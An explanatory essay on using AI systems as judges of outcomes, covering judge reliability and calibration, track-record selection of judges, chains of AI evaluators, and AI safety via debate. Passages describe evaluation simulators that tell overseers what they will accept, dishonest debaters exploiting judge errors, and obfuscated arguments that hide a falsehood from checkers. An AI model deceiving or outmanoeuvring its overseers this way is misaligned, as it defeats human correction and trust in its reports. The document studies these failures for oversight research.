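# AI systems as judges of outcomes and of how good the world is

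## What an AI judge is asked to decide and what would make it reliable

An AI judge is an AI system that examines an answer, an outcome or a state of the world and returns a verdict that people or other systems act on. The verdict may be a yes or no, a score, a ranking or a probability. Most judges today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and they mostly decide which of two answers is better or whether an event met the terms of a bet. Some writers discuss larger tasks. *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, considers handing AI systems the moral questions on which a good long-run future would depend.

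*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where a judge J takes an item x and a context C, such as instructions, marking criteria or reference answers, and returns a verdict ŷ. This basic judge relies only on the supplied text and what it learned in training. A newer kind of judge collects evidence before deciding, by running the code it is grading, opening the files that another system reported changing, or looking up the source of a claim. A judge of a law's effects would have to work this way, because nobody could supply it with all the relevant facts.

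### Where judges already work

The most familiar use of AI judges is comparing models. A developer gives two models the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The judge can do this thousands of times, far more cheaply than human graders could. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges to see how well they do it.

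Judges also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Often the judge works through a list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y),

where s is the judge's score on criterion cₖ and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. If three criteria carry weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a response that fully meets all but the second earns 0.7. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its models of that name, describes judging of this sort for tasks that no simple rule or test can verify, and there the model under training is itself the judge. A judge's mistake goes further here than one wrong grade, because training teaches the model to repeat whatever the judge rewarded.

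Forecasting is the use closest to judging outcomes. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues generated 1,499 questions about events due in late 2025, then used web-searching agents the following January to determine what had happened. Three copies of one model voted, and the researchers used a different model for the 131 questions on which the three disagreed. A human expert then independently answered 100 of the questions, taking about 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, gives its AI agent a smaller role. According to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts*, two employees each enter an outcome and the agent checks whether their answers match its own.

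### Reliability, consistency, validity and calibration

Reliability is how often a judge's verdicts are right on the kind of question people put to it. Consistency is how often the judge gives the same verdict when someone repeats the question or changes something irrelevant, such as the order of two answers. Researchers can measure consistency without knowing the right answers. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses consistency as a preliminary test and compares a judge with people only if the judge passes.

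A consistent judge can still be wrong much of the time. Suppose a judge reads reports on 100 past housing laws and decides whether each left its city better off, when in fact 60 did and 40 did not. The judge follows a crude rule of answering "better off" whenever the number of new homes rose, which happened in 50 of the 60 good cases and 30 of the 40 bad ones. It is therefore right about 50 good laws and 10 bad ones. The judge is perfectly consistent because it gives the same verdicts on every run, but its reliability is 60%, the same as if it had answered "better off" every time without reading the reports.

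Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky agreement, exposes the problem. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that chance would produce. The judge answers "better off" 80% of the time and the true rate is 60%, so pₑ = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Real judges can show a milder form of the same fault: Norman and colleagues found two that almost always repeated their own verdicts and yet leaned towards the answer in one position by more than ten percentage points.

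A verdict is valid if it measures what people think it measures. The imaginary judge measures construction, but its users think it measures welfare. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is steady but useless. It requires a valid judge to keep its verdict when an edit leaves the right answer unchanged, and to change its verdict when an edit changes the right answer. The tests covered seven judges and mostly used small edits to scientific claims. Judges that kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

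A test that is valid in one setting may also be invalid in another. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well on people. The dog scores zero, partly because it cannot read, and the score is a poor measure of its intelligence. Similarly, an AI judge validated on chatbot answers may not give valid judgments about laws.

A judge is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things it puts at 70% happen. If the housing judge claimed 60% confidence in every verdict instead of 90%, it would go from badly calibrated to perfectly calibrated without getting any better at telling good laws from bad. Testing calibration takes many questions because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, each event either happens or does not, which reveals little about its probability. If the true rate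 is 70%, the standard error of the measured rate is about ten percentage points with 20 questions, too large to rule out 60%, and about three with 200.

Asking several judges helps only if they err on different questions. In the forecasting study, the two copies of the model with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the differently prompted copy on 100 or more. None of the three would have declared any question void, although the human expert voided three in a sample of 100. Mistakes like these, which different judges tend to make on the same questions, are called correlated errors, and a unanimous vote does not reveal them.

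Researchers use the word "reliable" in different ways. Chen and colleagues call a judge reliable when its verdicts are consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to include validity, resistance to bias, independence of errors and a procedure that others can audit. How often such verdicts are right matters most to someone about to act on one.

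### How hard a question is to check

Suppose that in 2030 a country passes a law allowing apartment blocks on land previously reserved for single houses. Was the country better off in 2060 because of it? This question contains several smaller ones, which differ greatly in how anyone could check the answers.

| Kind of question | Example from the housing law | What checking would take |
|---|---|---|
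| Checkable now | How many apartments did builders start last year? | Permit records and a count |
| Checkable only later | What will the median rent be in 2060? | A thirty-year wait |
| Counterfactual | What would the median rent have been in 2060 without the law? | A history that nobody can observe |
| Value-laden | Do lower rents for tenants outweigh lower house prices for owners? | Agreement on what matters, as well as facts |
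| Requiring concepts people do not yet have | Did the new streets harm something in city life that nobody in 2030 can describe? | Someone to form the concept first |

A question is checkable if people can establish its answer independently of the judge, now or later, with resources they can spare. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a related distinction between crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, and fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they would struggle to write down the rule. The fuzzy tasks that are hard to check are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

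The order in the table is therefore only rough. Almost everyone agrees that pointless, intense pain is bad, though that is a judgement of value, and a plain question of fact can turn out to have two answers. In December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. El Financiero's *Los límites de los mercados de predicción* recounts that people who had bet on Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, won on Kalshi and lost on Polymarket, a rival exchange. Nobody disputed what the magazine had printed, but the exchanges differed over what it meant for the bet.

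Missing concepts are harder to illustrate, since any example has to come from the past. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues use this episode to show how wrong expert judgement can be, and it also shows how a question can depend on an idea nobody has yet. If a physicist in 1880 had asked how fast the Earth moves through the aether, the correct answer would have been that the question was a bad one. A judge that gave this answer would have seemed faulty, because the theory that made sense of it, special relativity, arrived only in 1905.

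The housing question itself divides into three parts.

An AI judge's answers about what happened can mostly be checked. By 2060 there will be records of rents, commuting times and the number of homes. The records will miss some of the relevant world state, meaning how things actually were. For example, nobody may have surveyed how many young adults stayed with their parents because they could not afford to leave. With enough money and foresight, people could have collected much of that information too.

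People could not fully check an answer about what would have happened without the law, however much they spent. Economists can compare the country with similar countries that kept the old rules, but over thirty years those countries will also differ in immigration, interest rates and much else, and some may copy the law. Parts of the question can be tested. If the government drew lots to decide which districts got the new rules first, a judge could predict the difference in rents after five years and people could check the prediction. That would test the judge on short-run effects in single districts, but not on what the law did to the whole country by 2060.

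Further observation cannot settle how to weigh gains and losses to different people. Suppose the law saves 3 million tenant households $2,000 a year each and costs 4 million owner households the equivalent of $2,500 a year each. The country loses $4 billion a year if every dollar counts equally, but gains $2 billion if a dollar to a tenant counts double because tenants are poorer. Over thirty years, the law also changes which people are counted, since some residents of 2060 would have lived elsewhere, or never been born, without it. Philosophers have long disputed whether one weighting is correct in the way a head count is correct.

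### When the judge is more capable than its checkers

An AI judge's conclusions can be hard to check because the judge is more capable than the people checking it, even when the outcome is not distant and no values are involved. A clerk with the rent register can check a forecast of the median rent in 2060 when that year comes, however sophisticated the system that made it. Two neighbours of equal ability who know all the facts can still disagree about how to weigh tenants' interests against owners'. Now suppose that in 2031 a judge examines a million-line simulation of the housing market and reports that it contains no error large enough to alter the results. The report is about the present and is true or false regardless of anyone's values, but the officials who asked for it cannot tell which because they cannot follow the work.

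Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says such a method has to work even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Sometimes this is easy. For example, a computer can find the prime factors of a number too large for any person to factor, and a person with a calculator can confirm them by multiplying. Few claims about housing markets can be checked so quickly.

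The gap in ability between the judge and the system it supervises also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

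A capability gap also affects which mistakes go uncaught. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval makes a system's work look correct to human reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The extreme case is an evaluation simulator (a human simulator, when the evaluator is a person), a system that gives the answers its evaluator would judge correct rather than the ones it believes. Its answers differ from those of an honest and accurate judge only where the evaluator is mistaken, which is where people most need the judge. The system may even have the right answer in its latent knowledge, meaning what its internal workings represent about the world, whether or not it reports it.

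### Four views

There are four main views on how far people could rely on a judge in cases like the housing law:

- A judge that has proved accurate across many checkable questions deserves trust on uncheckable ones, as in a plan that Bentham's Bulldog credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, because ways of reasoning that succeed on the former are likely to succeed on the latter.
- People can supervise a judge stronger than themselves by setting other systems to test its verdicts, for instance through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.
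- Good test results cannot certify a judge on questions beyond its checkers, because an evaluation simulator could pass the same tests.
- Judgements of value should stay with people, however accurate a judge becomes about facts.

People who hold these views disagree about whether a judge that is accurate on questions with an answer key will also be accurate on questions without one, and about whether people or weaker models can detect a stronger judge's errors. They also disagree about whether verdicts stay accurate once developers train other systems to satisfy the judge, since that training rewards anything the judge wrongly scores as success. Finally, they disagree about whether any standard makes verdicts on value correct or incorrect. If none does, there would be no right answer for a judge to find, even with every fact about the country in 2060, both with the law and without it.

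## The case for trusting a judge with a good record on checkable questions

People often decide whom to believe on a hard question by how well someone did on easier ones. They take an economist who has forecast rents well for twenty years seriously on the effects of a housing law, even though nobody can fully check the answer. Carl Shulman, known for his detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might change society, would choose an AI judge the same way.

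### Picking the judge by its record

As Bentham's Bulldog describes Shulman's plan, developers would train several systems far more capable than people and give each a different set of rules for forming beliefs. They would see which system did best in mathematics, the physical sciences, forecasting and other fields where people can check the answers. Then they would put the uncheckable questions to the winner and trust what it told them. The rules might vary in:

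- how much weight a system gives to intuitions
- whether it prefers intuitions about particular cases or about general principles
- how it ranks the qualities that make a theory good
- how much fit with the data it will give up for simplicity
- how it extends what it has learned from observation to questions that observation cannot settle.

On the housing law, for example, one system might start from the judgment that it is wrong to force an elderly tenant out of her home, and another from the principle that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. They could agree about every rent in the country and still reach different verdicts.

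Shulman explained the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit with a podcast. He would write rules for reasoning in plain language. One rule might require a system to state its hypothesis before looking at the data, and another might require it to check whether it would still accept an argument if the argument helped the opposite political party. Developers already train models to follow written rules about conduct, such as not lying. Researchers would measure how each reasoning rule changed a system's performance on questions with known answers, and keep the rules that improved it.

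Shulman's evidence that simple rules can matter a lot comes from Registered Reports, in which a journal accepts or rejects a study before anyone knows its results. He says that only about half the findings in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat the work, whereas findings from Registered Reports hold up about as often as they should.

He also wants the winning set of rules to be short. A long enough rulebook could simply list the answers to the test questions, so a perfect score would not be evidence of how well the system would do on new ones. As a further check, researchers would train a system to deceive them while obeying the rules. If it failed, the rules would probably also hold up against people who wanted to use AI systems for propaganda.

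The hardest part is testing a judge on questions with little evidence. Shulman suggests giving a system only the information available in 1900 and asking it to forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. People today could check answers that nobody in 1900 could have. The test fails if later knowledge slips into the training data, which is known as temporal leakage. The position paper *Evaluating Forecasting is More Difficult than Other LLM Evaluations* raises this as one of two problems with claims that AI systems forecast as well as people. The other is that a good test score may not carry over to forecasting in real use.

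Shulman adds that history supplies few independent tests of this kind. Once researchers have corrected a system's forecasts about quantum mechanics, they have also given it hints about nuclear weapons. The same problem would affect a test on housing. Suppose a judge forecasts rents in 500 districts and its errors in any two districts have a correlation of 0.1, because interest rates and migration affect them all. The number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information is

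n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

So even a weak correlation makes an impressive record much more modest. Shulman expects far larger datasets on matters that vary from person to person, such as how people's romantic lives turn out, than on the fate of whole economies.

### Naming the judge in advance

People could also use a trusted judge to settle questions they want to forecast now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists important questions that the big prediction markets may be missing, including whether pro-housing policies lower rents and by how much. Such questions are often hard to settle, and so are some narrow ones, such as bets on *Time* magazine's Person of the Year. Alexander thinks nobody can write rules in advance for every possible state of the world.

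One way round this is to name who will decide. Many of the questions in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) leave the answer to a "resolution council", a group of people who would make a subjective judgement. This works only if somebody is willing to serve on the council, and forecasters have to guess what its members will think.

Ozzie Gooen, head of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which builds software for making estimates, would have a standard AI process judge outcomes. The process would be a language model together with its instructions, search tools and other software, packaged so that anyone can run the same version. Forecasters would ask whether a particular process, averaged over 20 runs, will judge a project a failure in 2026, instead of whether people will generally consider it one.

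For the housing law, a statistics office might publish a package in 2030 containing a model, a list of sources it may search, and a prompt to judge whether the country is better off in 2060 because of the law. Anyone could run the package on invented histories of the next thirty years, such as one in which rents fall by a fifth and another in which rents fall but commutes double, to see what verdicts it returns. People would then forecast the share of runs that will return "better off" in 2060, when the office would run the package 2,000 times on the real records. If 1,300 runs returned "better off", the question would settle at 65%, and a forecast of 60% would score better than one of 90%.

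Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance. If the model returns "better off" 65% of the time, the standard error of the average is about 11 percentage points with 20 runs and about 1 point with 2,000. Running the package more times would not remove a bias that affects every run.

Fixing the package in 2030 prevents anyone from picking a judge that favors their side once the results are in. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, a newsletter article from a firm that invests in cryptocurrency businesses, describes a version for betting contracts. Whoever creates the contract records the exact model and prompt on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter, so that traders can inspect the judge before they bet. People may also find it easier to agree on a judge early. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits many of its ideas to Shulman,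 suggests that people will invest more readily in a new method while they still expect it to support their beliefs. Tenants' groups and owners' groups might both accept the package in 2030, when each expected to win, but the losing side probably wouldn't accept it in 2060.

However, the package will become outdated. A model trained in 2030 could draw on later economics only by looking it up, and Gooen expects a model's forecasts to get worse the longer ago it was trained. The office could instead promise to use whichever system has the best record in 2060. That system would probably be a better judge, but nobody could test it beforehand.

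A published list of sources also gives people something to tamper with. Astral Codex Ten recounts how Polymarket promised to use maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map wrongly showed the town as captured. Polymarket settled the bet as "yes", and the supposed Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved and fired a staff member.

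### What a forecast of a verdict is worth

A forecast that the judge will return "better off" is only indirectly a forecast that the country will be better off. Let p be the probability that the law helps. Let a be the chance that the judge returns "better off" if the law did help, and b the chance that it does so if the law did not. Forecasters who understand the judge will then put the probability of a favourable verdict at

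q = a·p + b·(1 − p), which means that p = (q − b) / (a − b).

Suppose forecasters give a 70% probability that the judge will approve a law. If the judge approves 90% of the laws that help and 30% of those that do not, the probability that this law helps is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 67%. If the judge approves 60% of the laws that do not help, the probability falls to about 33%. If it approves helpful and unhelpful laws equally often, the forecast gives no information about whether the law helps.

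So the forecast is useful only to people who know the judge's error rates. They could estimate those rates for short-run effects, for instance from districts that got the new rules by lottery, but they would have to assume that similar rates applied to the law's effect on the whole country by 2060. The forecasters will not correct the judge's mistakes, because a forecaster who knows that the judge overrates construction earns more by predicting that mistake than by correcting for it. Nobody would know which forecasters were good until 2060 unless the office also ran the judge on questions that came due sooner.

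Legislators deciding whether to pass the law might ask for two forecasts of the judge's verdict on the state of the country in 2060, one assuming the law passes and one assuming it fails. The difference between the forecasts may not be the effect of the law. For example, if parliament is more likely to pass the law during a boom, the first forecast will be higher partly because of the boom.

Scott Alexander works through the same problem on Astral Codex Ten with an imaginary election. One party's policies would add three percentage points more to economic growth than the other's, but the forecasts of growth under each party differ by only 1.4 points, because a chance discovery of oil would both raise growth and help the other party win. He proposes forecasting what the two forecasts will be on the day before the election, when everyone will know whether there is oil. In his example this recovers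 the full three points, though he accepts that causes still unknown on that day could distort the result.

### Why a good record might carry over

The case depends on whether a judge that does well on checkable questions will also do well on those that cannot be checked. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people already know many things they cannot check. For example, it is reasonable to believe that stars that have moved beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of great age.

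Bentham's Bulldog thinks philosophers also know some less obvious things, such as that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average welfare, is the wrong theory of ethics. Developers could plausibly reproduce in an AI system whatever allows people to know such things.

The argument also holds that human philosophical ability arose as a by-product. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, and solving philosophical puzzles did not help with that. But it produced a general ability to reason, along with some intuitions, which people could also use to do philosophy. Systems that become very good at reasoning about checkable questions might gain philosophical ability in the same way. Developers could also aim for it directly, which evolution never did.

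Someone might object that moral facts depend on human attitudes, so it is no surprise that humans know about them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human attitudes do not determine whether God exists or which theory of time is true, yet people seem able to make progress on those questions too. If moral facts did depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, an AI system's task would be easier, because what people would value can be checked. A system that cannot feel pain might not grasp why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog expects systems trained on human writing to pick up many human intuitions anyway, and suggests building conscious systems if they do not.

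In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that disputes about values have often rested on false claims of fact. When people opposed letting women into various professions, some argued that women did not want to enter them, though that would have given little reason for a ban. A judge that was good only at facts could have exposed mistakes of this kind. Similarly, much of the disagreement over the housing law might go away if everyone knew how it would affect rents.

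The historical argument seems to me the most secure, since it requires only that the judge be right about facts. The argument from evolution depends on the premise that people have a good deal of moral knowledge, and only people have ever assessed whether they do. The comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that premise.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at "maybe 60%". The estimate has no date and covers every way of building them, including having each generation of systems evaluate a more capable one. It is therefore not the probability that Shulman's plan would work, although Bentham's Bulldog calls that plan arguably the most promising. Bentham's Bulldog is more confident in the weaker claim that AI systems would probably come closer to the right answers than people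 do, even if they did not reach them. That may be enough for someone choosing between an AI judge and a human committee.

### Whether the same methods work everywhere

Bentham's Bulldog concedes the main objection, which is that good ways of reasoning about checkable questions may not be good ways of reasoning about other questions. A system might do well in science mostly by finding simple theories that fit the data, but in ethics it might also need to start from the right intuitions. If it reasoned carefully from the wrong ones, its conclusions would be consistent but mistaken.

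The two imaginary judges of the housing law show how this could happen. One started from the view that forcing out an elderly tenant is wrong, and the other from the view that a dollar is worth more to the poor than to the rich. If they forecast rents equally well, their scores would be tied, and Shulman's plan would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Different questions of fact may also call for different methods. Forethought's 2024 article contrasts building technology with understanding the world, which includes forecasting, policy and philosophy. People who build technology usually find out sooner whether something worked, and can more often use precise mathematical models. Understanding the world tends to need messy information from many fields, and political bias is more of a danger. If these differences affect which methods work best, a judge's record in mathematics or programming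 is weak evidence about its verdict on a housing law, and its record of judging the effects of past housing laws would be much better.

Bentham's Bulldog has two replies. First, training might also improve a system's starting intuitions. People tend to neglect the size of a problem because they cannot picture large numbers, and a highly capable system might not share that weakness. Second, the plan gets about as close to assurance as anyone can, because it is hard to see what could be trusted on philosophy if a system that reasons superbly everywhere else cannot.

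In the comments on Forethought's site, one reader questions the second reply. The reader argues that if checkable and uncheckable questions differ in ways that matter, people can think about the differences and adjust for them instead of just extrapolating from test scores. Bentham's Bulldog responds by amending the plan so that developers would also test systems on uncheckable questions that people are confident they can answer. For example, a judge that approved of evicting families because of their religion would fail. These tests would rule out some terrible judges, but they would not help people choose between the two judges of the housing law, which disagree about something people are unsure of.

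The reader answers that people should also ask whether a system's basic principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Counting some philosophical answers as "right" for the test leaves open how to decide which ones to count.

The plan could also use several judges. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of the systems with the best records, so that one system's peculiarities do not decide the verdict. Forethought's article imagines people of different political affiliations each training their own truth-seeking system and noticing where the systems agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the systems had all learned their intuitions from the same books and websites.

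Another reader of the essay on Forethought's site argues that even knowledge of things we can't check comes from observation. People believe that stars too distant to see still exist because a theory of physics, tested on things they can see, implies that the edge of the visible universe is only the greatest distance from which light can have reached us. The reader thinks we gain ethical knowledge in the same way.

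The example of the stars shows that a good record should carry over to questions people can't check only if they have reason to think the method works as well on those questions as on the ones they can check. Economists can give part of such a reason for estimates of what the country's rents would have been without the law, because the forces that set rents in the test districts also operate elsewhere. It is much less clear what the reason would be for ethical questions, because even a theory that predicts rents perfectly does not imply anything about how much a tenant's loss should count against an owner's gain.

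## The case for checking a stronger judge with weaker ones and structured argument

Some researchers would check a judge's verdicts directly instead of relying on its track record. People could do this without matching the judge's ability if recognising good work is easier than producing it.

Some tasks are clearly easier to judge than to do. Someone who could never work out the joint movements for a robot's backflip can see whether the robot lands on its feet. In other cases, whether people can judge depends on what they get to look at. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of the board game Go. Only a player about as strong as AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, can tell whether one of its moves is good. But a novice can watch two copies of the program play on to the end and see which has the higher score.

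It is unclear whether philosophy is easier to judge than to do. Bentham's Bulldog argues that it is easier to see that the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do philosophy at his level. But people who admire Parfit's arguments often reject his conclusions, so being able to recognise skill doesn't mean being able to recognise the right answer. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that even in mathematics, people have believed incorrect proofs for years.

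### A ladder of evaluators

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan that relies on people being able to recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own. Human philosophers design tests for AI systems and grade the answers, and developers modify the systems to do better. This should produce a system somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. That system then grades the next one, and so on for as long as each grader can recognise work better than its own.

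The philosophers would grade the quality of the reasoning and try not to reward agreement with their own views. A philosopher who sided with owners on the housing law would have to give high marks to a well-argued case for tenants. A wrong answer would count against a system only if it was bad enough to show that the reasoning had failed, such as concluding that the Earth is flat.

Small errors could build up. Suppose, for illustration, that each system keeps 95% of its grader's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, and nothing restores the other 5%. After ten steps, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the philosophers' original standard is left. Each new system should be more skilful than the last, but extra skill does not repair a distorted standard. If the first system slightly overrates arguments with a lot of mathematics in them, it will prefer successors that overrate them too, and the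 tenth system may be very good at producing such arguments.

The correction has to come from outside the chain. Philosophers could grade a sample of the work at every step, though they would understand less of it each time. Developers could add questions with known answers, which would catch mistakes of logic and fact more easily than mistakes about value. If such checks cut the loss at each step from 5% to 1%, about 90% of the standard would remain after ten steps.

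Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several systems at each stage and trusting them where they agree. Suppose two separate ladders each end in a system that is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The two systems will agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the questions and be right on 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%, of those. This modest gain would be smaller if the same philosophers had started both ladders and passed on the same errors.

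The ladder could also fail if skill in philosophy does not lead to a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that an ideal Kantian, who bases ethics on duties, might be as good a philosopher as an ideal utilitarian, who bases it on welfare. The reply is that people with enough competence in biology can see that evolution is true, and people with enough competence in philosophy may likewise see that some moral theories are true. The comparison is weak because biologists had fossils and breeding experiments to settle their disputes.

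### How a debate works

A grader on the ladder has to assess the whole of a more capable system's work. In debate, the judge may have to assess only one small part of it, because a second system of equal ability looks for the part that is wrong. Irving and colleagues describe the basic game in four steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
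3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true things.

One system's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by covering for its opponent. Developers would train a system by having it debate copies of itself many times. After training, they could use the answer it gives in the second step without holding a debate.

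In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each makes the objection most likely to win, rather than listing everything relevant about beaches and weather, and the debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali was a good counter to Alaska.

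Debate works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. There is some reason to expect this, since a liar has to keep every part of a false story consistent with the facts, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Suppose the judge cannot see a photograph of a cat, and Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice points to a small green patch and says it is the cat's eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, but when Alice questions this, he also has to explain why there is no green just above or below it.

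Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test. It could fail if the judge already believes the lie, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. A system that had learned to predict the judge's mistakes, as an evaluation simulator does, could then win by exploiting them.

The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can confirm answers that come with a short proof, a class of problems known as NP. Irving and colleagues show that if both debaters play perfectly, the same program can judge every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Mathematicians widely believe that PSPACE contains far more problems than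 NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2⁴⁰, which is about 1.1 trillion. She also has to state how many are in the lower half of that range, and subtraction gives the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 rounds they reach a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does 40 subtractions and one primality test, and if Alice's total is right, Bob cannot win.

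The judge may not have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that if a circuit of s logic gates could answer a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log s + 3 bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion gates.

A judge who can check only one small step could supervise reasoning far too long for anyone to read, as long as the debaters always find the step that matters. In the PSPACE result, they always find it because they have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for what real systems might do.

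Some factual parts of the housing question would suit this method. Suppose that in 2060 officials want to know how many apartments stand on land where the law newly allowed apartments, but there are too many records to read. Alice says 400,000.

- Alice divides the total among ten regions, and Bob disputes only her figure of 90,000 for the coast.
- She divides the 90,000 among the coastal towns, and he disputes the 7,000 she gives for one port.
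- She divides the 7,000 among its buildings, and he disputes one with 240 apartments.
- Bob says that apartments were already legal on that site before the law, and the judge looks at the zoning map for 2029.

If Bob is right about the map, Alice's total is wrong, but an error of 240 apartments would hardly matter to the officials. They would do better to ask whether the total was above 350,000. Where the evidence is uncertain, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it was overconfident.

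It is harder to debate what rents would have been without the law. Suppose Alice defends her estimate with a simulation that includes chance events, such as recessions and changes in migration. If she is dishonest, she can choose those events so that each is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, which leaves Bob no single step to object to. Irving and colleagues leave open how a natural form of debate could handle such simulations.

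### Arguments too large to search

The limits on real debaters' computing power turned out to matter a great deal. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as the debaters and the judge. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. One such tactic was to use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this in a debate between AI systems, developers could save a copy of the system when it made the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which would not know how the debate had gone since.

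They found no such remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These arguments reach a false conclusion and are so large that neither debater can find the mistake, even though both know there is one.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater arguing that it is prime can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without narrowing down where the factors lie. The dishonest debater doesn't know either, and can say that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere.

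Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than showing that they exist. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater supports that claim with another of the same kind, and keeps going this way. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

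Suppose Alice supports an estimate of the housing law's effects with 10,000 small claims about who moved where and why, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Bob may be sure, from studying hundreds of similar laws, that the estimate is wrong, but he can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest Bob would say the same if all 10,000 claims were true.

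Barnes and Christiano think experts often know things this way, through experience they cannot turn into steps a layperson could check. Making the debaters write everything out would not help much because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI system's reasoning can be short while the version people could check is too long for the system to produce.

### Letting a debater be unsure

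If nobody can find the mistake, the rules could stop requiring the honest debater to find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two systems different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They split that claim in the same way and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

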